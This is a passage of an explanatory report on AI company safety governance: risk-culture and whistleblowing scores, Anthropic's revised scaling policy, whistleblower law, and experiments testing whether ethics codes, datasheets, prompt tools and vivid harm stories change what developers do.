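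Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for committing to interview engineers about early signs of risk and to hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory security training, and xAI got 50% partly for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on speaking up, while Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. The paper again puts eight companies at 10% or lower, but it also gives OpenAI 25%, so the correct number is at most seven. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

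All these scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct. A company could hold excellent safety drills without mentioning them in its framework, or promise drills and never hold one. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The low scores show that most companies left risk culture out of the document that explains how they manage risk. This suggests they gave it little attention, but it is weak evidence about what happens in their meetings.

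### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, including news reports and companies' answers to a survey. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every area.

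The governance grade depends on a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The institute itself rated each policy's quality by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10. The table compares the five companies that appear in both evaluations.

| Company | Speaking up, in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
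|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or lower | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 25% or lower | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |

The two evaluations differ sharply on xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for promising in its framework to protect whistleblowers, but the institute found few details of how that protection would work. Google DeepMind scores well on policy quality although its policy is not public, because it described the policy in the survey. The institute cannot verify such answers and has to assume they are true.

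None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how many people suffer retaliation. None scored for continuing to check for retaliation after an investigation ends.

The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were harshest on Meta, which had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former director from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Meta says she broke a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) that she signed when she left.

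Other cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Outsiders can't tell whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal. Sworn testimony can help because the other side can challenge it, but it doesn't always support the complainant. A Google sales employee told a London tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims.

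The institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that nobody suffered any or that nobody dared to talk about it. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of reports.

The institute's description of best practice includes a more direct measure, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It cites no such survey for any of the nine companies. A large company could run one in a week, though the results would be unreliable if employees doubted that their answers were anonymous.

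### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental costs, or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper did not meet Google's standards for publication and ignored work on making models more efficient. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company in breach of its security policies.

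The institute notes that Google has often presented such dismissals as disputes about security or academic quality. Both explanations could be sincere, since companies have to protect files and researchers sometimes overlook relevant work. But within three months the team had lost both its leaders after a dispute over a paper that criticised a technology central to Google's business. Colleagues deciding whether to publish similar criticism would have noticed this, whatever Google's motives were.

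OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

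Leike's account is unusually good evidence because he ran the team and named a specific resource it lacked, but he was only one witness describing one part of the company. Moving safety researchers into product teams might even give them more influence over releases, since they would be present when decisions arise.

Journalists then discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about this threat, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

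These agreements also matter to outsiders, because they make former employees' silence uninformative. If ten safety researchers left a company and none criticised it, their silence would be mildly reassuring if they were free to talk, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from it if talking would cost each of them most of their savings.

### How protected reporting is meant to work

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about risks from AI. Rules on protected reporting try to provide one. For example, an engineer who discovers that managers left a failed safety test out of a report first uses an internal channel, anonymously if necessary, and someone independent of those managers investigates. If nothing happens, the engineer can go to a regulator. The employer may not dismiss or demote the engineer for reporting at any stage,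 and no contract can forbid the report.

Internal reporting matters because most people start there. According to *Call on AI companies*, a forum post urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to solve the problem internally. That figure excludes people whose reports earned no award and those whose employers fixed the problem.

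Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their policies, though both have gaps. The institute gives OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and gives Anthropic none for either. The scores are reversed for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other. In July 2024, Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements. Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework that complaints about the executive in charge of the framework would have a route to the board, but the institute gave its 2026 policy no points for a separate channel for complaints about executives.

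California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of this into law. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

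The Californian protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may fall outside it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law therefore does not protect a data scientist who reports that a ranking tool disadvantages carers. It also does not cover disclosures to a newspaper.

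EU law is broader. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires organisations with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can also report directly to the authorities, or to the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of it. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, this should include someone who reports that a company never properly tested its ranking tool.

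The United States has no equivalent national rule for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or violations of the law, and would stop employers from removing that protection by contract. The institute's list of relevant American rules, which runs to June 2026, contains only state laws.

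No study cited here measures whether these rules lead more people to report problems, or companies to fix more of them. Legal protection also works slowly. An engineer who wins a retaliation case after two years may get compensation, but the model will have been in use all that time.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which presents itself as especially concerned with safety. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, and to a pause if it could not provide them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

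Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, since stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

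The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, it publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

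The old promise was already weaker than many people thought. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version only 50% on pausing, and it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones got ahead. But employees had apparently described it as firm. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the reaction to the new version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises could be relied on.

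In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The center accused Anthropic of weakening its scaling policy, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage.

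The second charge is accurate, although the statement's word "quietly" does not fit the February weakening of Anthropic's pledges, which the company announced and explained at length. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, and the institute credits it with a generally positive record on policy. But in October 2026 a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the bill's terms and quotes the reply of Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted.

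The signatories were judging Anthropic's public conduct, not its daily practice. A company can weaken a promise while its engineers continue to report problems freely. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, yet the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest governance grade of the nine companies. These two judgements are compatible, because the company with the highest grade may still not be safe.

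The institute reports that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that could review its decisions, but Stelling and colleagues found that a revision replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" and gave no clear justification.

### Can a company bind itself?

A company that can revise a promise without anyone else's agreement will tend to keep it only while keeping it costs less than dropping it. In an invented example, dropping a promise to pause would cost a company $300 million in lost customers and staff. While its nearest rival is a year behind, a three-month pause might cost $100 million, so the company keeps the promise. Once the rival has caught up, the same pause might cost $2 billion, so the company revises the promise. The promise therefore fails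 when competition is fiercest, which is when people most need it.

Revisable promises may still be useful. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. If so, the policy is one of the few measures in this field that can be credited with changing a released system. But this is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. Anthropic also says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this case doesn't show whether the company would follow the policy if the cost were high.

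Companies could instead promise to pause if their rivals do. This promise is easier to keep, and if every leading company made one and could check on the others, all of them might stop together. But each company might wait for another to pause first. The institute points out that current proposals of this kind don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Promises that depend on what competitors do can also lower standards, because a company can use a rival's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own.

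There is a good case for keeping commitments revisable. Companies wrote the first ones before they knew what their models would be able to do, and a badly placed threshold could stop harmless work or miss a real danger. Rigid rules can also bias how test results are interpreted, because if crossing a threshold automatically halts a company's work, everyone who interprets the tests has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Silicon Valley Bank similarly changed its assumptions when a stress test produced an unwelcome result. Revising a promise before a crisis is also more honest than breaking it during one, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

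These arguments support letting a company revise a commitment, but not letting it do so alone and immediately. A company could promise that any weakening will take effect only after six months, will never apply to a model already in training, and will need the consent of people who have no financial stake. Anthropic has a trust that could give this consent, whose five members hold no shares and can eventually choose most of the board. But Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company only to consult the trust about changes, and a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the trust's powers.

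The law currently does little to stop revisions. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to secretly violate its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million, but the company can still easily rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rule for all frontier developers would remove the argument that rivals are racing ahead, at least in countries that adopted it. According to Anthropic's own policy, outside governance of every frontier developer is probably the best way to put the policy's recommendations into practice.

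## Do codes, training and checklists change what developers do?

A company that weakens its safety framework usually has to do so in public, but a developer can ignore a code of ethics without anyone noticing. Researchers rarely give codes, training or checklists to some developers and withhold them from others to see whether these make a difference. The 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed relied mostly on interviews, surveys and workshops.

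Most of the experiments are small and took each participant no more than an hour or two. One field experiment with about 400 engineers examined the models they built, but the other studies mainly recorded what developers noticed or said they would do. Stated intentions are only weak evidence of what developers decide.

### Eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code does this, in a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

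Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, mostly based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

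The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

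This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on that question runs from about 13 percentage points fewer people willing to write the software to 24 points more. Reading the code could have dissuaded one professional in eight from writing it, and the study would probably have missed the effect. The effect would have had to be about 27 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

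The comparison group had also heard about ethics, so if any mention of ethical standards makes people more careful, both groups benefited and the experiment could detect only the code's additional effect. The researchers also preferred scenarios that had divided people in a pilot study, because the code would have no effect on an easy one. But developers may disagree about a dilemma because the code doesn't settle it.

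The study measured intentions because the software engineering researchers interviewed in the pilot were reluctant to discuss their own decisions. Promising to act ethically in a questionnaire is easier than doing so under a deadline, so if reading a code doesn't change what people say they would do, it seems unlikely to change what they do. A code may still help in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure. For example, a developer who refuses a manager's request can point to the code, which is easier than defending a personal objection. McNamara and colleagues also cite several experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

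Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, use the experiment to support their case that ethical guidelines are not enough and that AI needs regulation. The experiment is weak support for this, because it tested one reading of one code. Emerson Murphy-Hill, quoted by NC State (2018), said only that the team was "unable to find any effect". Corrêa and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. Doctors who break the rules of medicine can lose their licence to practise, but software developers need no licence, so a professional body has little it can take away from them.

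More encouragingly, McNamara and colleagues found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The study didn't control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may simply care more about ethics. Still, the difference suggests that a memorable case might influence developers more than a list of principles.

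### Compulsory methods and training

Developers who read a code of ethics have to work out for themselves how it applies. RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics, takes them through a decision in nine steps. *Ethically Aligned Design* studied five teams of four or five bachelor's students who had to use RESOLVEDD while designing a futuristic product on a university course in Finland.

The students saw little value in the procedure, but following it left a written record of their decisions and reasons, and the researchers thought it made the students reflect more on their own responsibility. The students still didn't take responsibility for the product. Some teams said it was only a prototype, and others passed responsibility to the user.

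The researchers concluded that the mere presence of an ethics tool makes developers more responsible, even when they use it unwillingly. But the study had no comparison group, so the students might have reflected just as much on any course that asked about ethics. The researchers also concluded that commitment to such a method ends when the outside pressure ends. This is a plausible prediction, based on the students' lack of enthusiasm while they had to use the procedure, but the researchers report no observations from after the course.

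Employees can be just as unenthusiastic. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written training modules and templates, and coached data scientists in person. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the researchers attended. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to, and another team completed theirs afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

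Making the templates compulsory would have produced more completed templates, but not necessarily more thought, because data scientists at this organisation did the minimum even when their managers asked them directly.

These observations are discouraging, but they don't establish whether training works, because nobody compared the organisation with a similar one that offered no training. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an ethics course changes the decisions developers make at work. Deng and colleagues list limited training among the main barriers to responsible AI, which shows that practitioners lack training, but not that providing it would help.

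A course alone may change little. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, cites earlier interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder, which found that it was hard to get students to value ethics because they believed employers did not. Even if a good course taught the data scientist on the ranking tool's team why a missing branch matters, it could not make the product owner welcome the news the day before a release.

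### A flawed set of photographs

A datasheet is a standard document that records who collected a dataset, how they collected it, which people it covers and what it may be unsuitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether reading a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The experiment appeared as a paper in 2021.

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them a task with several problems built in. In the task, a jewellery chain wanted to use facial recognition to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior" in its shops. The people in the 171 sample photographs were mostly men (71%) and mostly white (89%), and had not necessarily agreed to this use. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they explored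 the material and planned what to do.

Reading the datasheet was optional, but 10 of the 11 participants who were given it did so. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 who had no datasheet. The gap is in the expected direction, but the groups are tiny. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance in about 15% of such experiments.

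Participants' remarks while reading are better evidence. Four of the seven first raised an ethical problem while they had the datasheet open. Another participant, who had called face detection "scary" at the start, joked about the datasheet and dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task. When the participant reached the statement that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, they said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think beyond the task.

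The datasheet acknowledged two of the problems, the skewed sample and the lack of consent, so some participants may have repeated what they read. Datasheets that work this way would still be useful at work, provided their writers know about the problems and admit them. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Participants in both groups may have noticed more problems than they would have a year earlier.

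It is harder to tell whether the datasheet improved decisions. All four participants who considered replacing all the photographs had a datasheet, but the most drastic response, stopping the project, came from someone without one. Participants who noticed a problem also didn't always find a sensible solution. One saw that the photographs showed too few people with dark skin and planned to automatically darken the skin of the white people in them. Another had the same idea but dropped it after realising that faces differ in more than colour.

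At the end of the session, Boyd asked everyone whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By then, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one. The exception was the person who had left the datasheet unread. Asking takes much less effort than writing a datasheet, but people who hear the question at every meeting may start answering "no" out of habit. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals instead.

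For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one company and had them answer the questions in a datasheet. The study was about what practitioners need from data documentation, so it doesn't show whether writing a datasheet changes their decisions.

### Suggestions while writing a prompt

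Many people now build AI applications by writing prompts, which are instructions for a language model, and may never examine a dataset. In a design study with ten such people at Google, none of the six without responsible AI expertise said they usually thought about harm while writing prompts.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that sits inside the program where people write prompts. Farsight matches the prompt to news reports about similar AI failures. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use or misuse the application, whom this would affect and what harm it could do. The user can edit these suggestions and add others in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

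The researchers recruited 42 people at one large technology company and divided them into three groups of 14. Everyone first spent a few minutes listing possible harms from a tool that summarises emails, with no help. The groups then thought about a tool that detects toxic text, one using Farsight, one using Farsight Lite and one using a written guide. Finally, everyone worked on a tool that summarises articles, again without help.

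Between the first and last lists, the average number of harms rose by 2.4 in the Farsight group and 3.0 in the Farsight Lite group, and fell by 0.1 in the group with the written guide. The researchers call the full version more effective "across all measures", which doesn't fit these figures, but both versions did clearly better than the guide. Participants had no help with the last list, so they must have learned something and not just copied the tool's suggestions. Several said they now thought first about who would use the application, and in what situation, instead of how the model might fail.

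A longer list is only useful if the harms on it matter. Seven people, four of them members of the research team, rated how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which group had listed them. The average ratings did not change significantly in any group. But the raters hardly agreed: on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this inconsistent could easily have hidden a real change in quality.

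The last task closely resembled the first and came straight after participants had used the tool, so the study doesn't show what they would notice in a different project a month later. Farsight also didn't help them fix the harms it listed. Some suggested remedies anyway, such as a right of appeal for people whose posts the toxicity detector removes, and one wondered whether the application was worth building. Others found the list upsetting because they could do so little about it. One participant warned that people have an "empathy quota", so worrying about these harms might displace more useful work.

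### Vivid stories

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it already. To reach others, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning models and used a survey to screen out applicants who were very interested in responsible AI. Five of the 29 practitioners it tested still turned out to be enthusiasts.

Their intervention was the "sticky story", a short account of harm that the participant's own project could cause, written by a language model to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule repairs to its lifts. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the only employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

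Each participant filled in two parts of a Microsoft assessment form for a project of their own. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second part, the researchers randomly gave each participant either sticky stories or ordinary stories of similar length that the model had written from a simple instruction. The table shows the averages.

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
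| Minutes on first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

According to the paper's introduction, sticky stories made people spend ten times as long, but the results show a smaller effect. People with sticky stories spent about three times as long on the second part as on the first, and twice as long as people with ordinary stories. The difference is still large, and reading alone doesn't explain it, because two stories of about 175 words take perhaps two minutes to read.

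The increase from the first part to the second is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups. Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second part. The group that would later get sticky stories also happened to be quicker on the first part, which exaggerates its increase. Some of the new categories may also have come straight from the stories. One participant first said that stereotyping didn't apply to the project, then read a story about it and added it to the list.

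Vivid stories can also mislead. The researchers compared 240 stories about sample applications and rated 89% of the sticky ones as relevant, against 98% of the ordinary ones. The sticky ones scored lower because some were too dramatic. After reading about how an algorithm ruined one carer's career, a team may focus on that case and overlook a small disadvantage that affects thousands of applicants. The researchers picked the most severe stories to get people's attention, so a team would need another way to find out which harms are common.

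Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories all described changes, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to change something and one had plans but had not acted on them. These replies are the only evidence from any of these experiments of what people did afterwards, and they are very weak evidence. People who had done something were more likely to reply, nobody checked their answers, and a team might tighten its labelling for other reasons.

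### What the more successful measures had in common

The table compares the measures on four features that might explain the results.

| Measure | Specific to the task? | When developers used it | Main effort | Who required it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code (McNamara and colleagues) | No | Before and during the decisions | Working out what it implies | Researchers | No detectable change in intentions |
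| RESOLVEDD (*Ethically Aligned Design*) | No | During the project | Nine steps and written records | Teachers | A record of decisions |
| Templates and training (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*) | Partly | Alongside projects, or afterwards | Filling in forms | Sometimes managers | Minimal use |
| Datasheet (Boyd) | Yes | While exploring the data | Reading | Nobody | More problems noticed, possibly by chance |
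| Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues) | Yes | After writing a prompt | Reviewing suggestions | Researchers | Longer lists of harms |
| Sticky stories (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*) | Yes | While filling in an assessment | Reading, then thinking | Researchers | More time and more kinds of harm |

The measures that seem to have changed what developers did gave them information about the system or data they were working on. In the ECCOLA experiment, for example, student teams who got cards for their project wrote more requirements about people. Developers using the ACM code or RESOLVEDD had to work out for themselves how it applied to their system or data. Many may need help with this, since only about a third of the developers Olson and colleagues surveyed said it was always clear to them how their code affected the product's users.

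But being specific is not enough. Participants skimmed the ordinary stories, even though these were also about their own projects. One asked whether it was okay to just copy a story into the form. Surprise or severity must have made some of the difference, but the experiment can't separate them because the sticky stories had both.

Nobody has tested timing by itself, for instance by giving some developers a datasheet while they explore the data and others the same datasheet a week earlier. Timing probably matters, though. When the data scientist on the ranking tool's team proposed leaving out a branch, a note in the data about which employees the branch contained would have been on the screen, while a course from the previous spring would have helped only if the data scientist remembered it at that moment.

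Even a well-timed prompt can become as easy to ignore as a cookie banner if it appears every day. Designers of security warnings have struggled with this for years. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) tried nudging data scientists inside their programming software to complete a model's documentation, especially the parts on ethics. The sticky stories paper cites research suggesting that such nudges may get people to act at first without changing their habits, and may sometimes make them less likely to follow through.

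The effect of effort is not straightforward. Farsight made it easy for users to start because it drafted the first ideas. The written guide may have tired people out, which is how the researchers explain why three participants listed fewer harms after using it. But sticky stories were meant to make people work harder, and they did. A useful measure may need to make it easy to start thinking about harm and hard to stop after two minutes.

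Requirements are the hardest feature to judge. In the experiments with Farsight and sticky stories, a researcher asked participants to list harms and waited for them to do it. In the organisation researchers observed, most people avoided the task or did as little as they could. The experiments therefore show what developers can notice when they look for harms, but a company first has to get them to look. A compulsory review could do that, and a specific prompt might then stop them from just ticking boxes. No study has tested the two together against either one alone.

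This pattern comes from a handful of very different studies, and differences in what they measured could also explain much of it. McNamara and colleagues asked people to choose what to do, while the studies with better results mostly counted the problems people noticed. The code might have helped McNamara's participants if they had been asked to list ethical problems, and Farsight might have made no difference if its users had had to choose between releasing an application and delaying it.

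The people who designed Farsight and the sticky stories also tested them, whereas McNamara and colleagues tested a code that others had written. Boyd used other researchers' datasheet format but filled it in for the experiment, partly with invented details. People who test their own tool have more reason to choose a task that suits it, even if they analyse the results honestly.

The participants also had nothing to lose by being thorough. For example, the Farsight user who wondered whether the application was worth building had no client waiting for it. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 25 people whose teams put investors' expectations first said that this interfered with ethical considerations.

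## Do process measures change the finished system and its effects on people?

Most of the experiments with codes, datasheets and vivid stories ended before anyone had built anything. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model, then measured how biased the models were.

### Four hundred models for one task

About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large university. Most of this group had already graduated, and they averaged 1.2 years of work experience. The other engineers were freelancers, who averaged almost four years. All the engineers had to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found in a job application. They trained their models on data from an OECD survey of adult skills, then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, making 8.2 million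 predictions in total. The researchers knew the real scores. They also fed the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups.

| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Training data with a realistic flaw in who was included | The baseline for the other groups |
| Training data without the flaw | Less bias, and more hours of work |
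| Flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not because of less bias |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting such flaws | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but worse models overall than with the reminder alone |

In the trial's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. This flaw resembles the missing branch in the ranking tool's data.

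Better data mattered most. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers, who worked more hours and responded more strongly to rewards when their data were good. This is probably because an extra hour of work improves the model more when the data are good. A manager who offers a bonus for fairness may therefore get little from it if the branch's records are still missing.

This result doesn't count against process measures, because a good planning meeting could lead somebody to notice that data are missing and pay to collect them. But the researchers supplied the better data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether any meeting, role or checklist would have led a team to collect them.

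The reminder is the cheapest measure in the experiment, but it could make models more accurate without making them less biased. A model's average squared error is the square of its bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how widely its errors scatter around that average). Suppose the engineers' models underrate women by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. The models are more accurate but still underrate women by 10 points on average, so a company that tracked only accuracy would wrongly think the reminder had made its model fairer.

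The guide shows that a sensible measure can backfire. Engineers who received it did worse at reducing bias, as a group, than those who received only the reminder. Those who understood the guide did reduce bias, but they may have been better engineers to begin with. Understanding was not assigned at random, so the fair comparison includes everyone who received the guide. Most engineers did not follow its advice, although the researchers had kept it short and free of jargon.

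The four-page summary of the experiment gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The registered plan was for 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers, but only 60 freelancers took part. The trial was registered 17 days after its official start, so the registration is a weaker safeguard against choosing the analysis afterwards. For most participants the task was graded homework, and no employer used the models to hire anyone. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the third level of effect, the system, but only for unreleased models.

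No larger experiment of this kind seems to have followed. Deng and colleagues found that controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field, and theory hasn't made up for the lack of them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, argues that work on fairness is still trial and error because nobody can predict which changes to the data will make a model treat groups in a given way. A team that discovers the missing branch knows it should get the records, but has to retrain the model to find out how much they help.

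Teams also look harder for some mistakes than for others. In a randomised experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025), applicants for research jobs were almost 20% more likely to catch a coding error when it gave an unexpected result. A data scientist who expects carers to rank low may never check why they do.

### Diversity and shared errors

The same experiment is one of the few tests of whether diverse teams build fairer systems. Women, minority engineers and engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test did not write less biased code than the others. The finding is less certain for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the participants, or roughly 20 people.

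However, engineers from the same group tended to make the same mistakes, and this was especially true of men. Averaging the predictions of a man's model and a woman's model therefore worked better than averaging those of two men's models. When two models are equally good, the variance of their averaged error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2,

where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between the two. If two men's errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the variance by 20%. If a man's and a woman's have a correlation of 0.4, it cuts the variance by 30%. (Both correlations are invented.)

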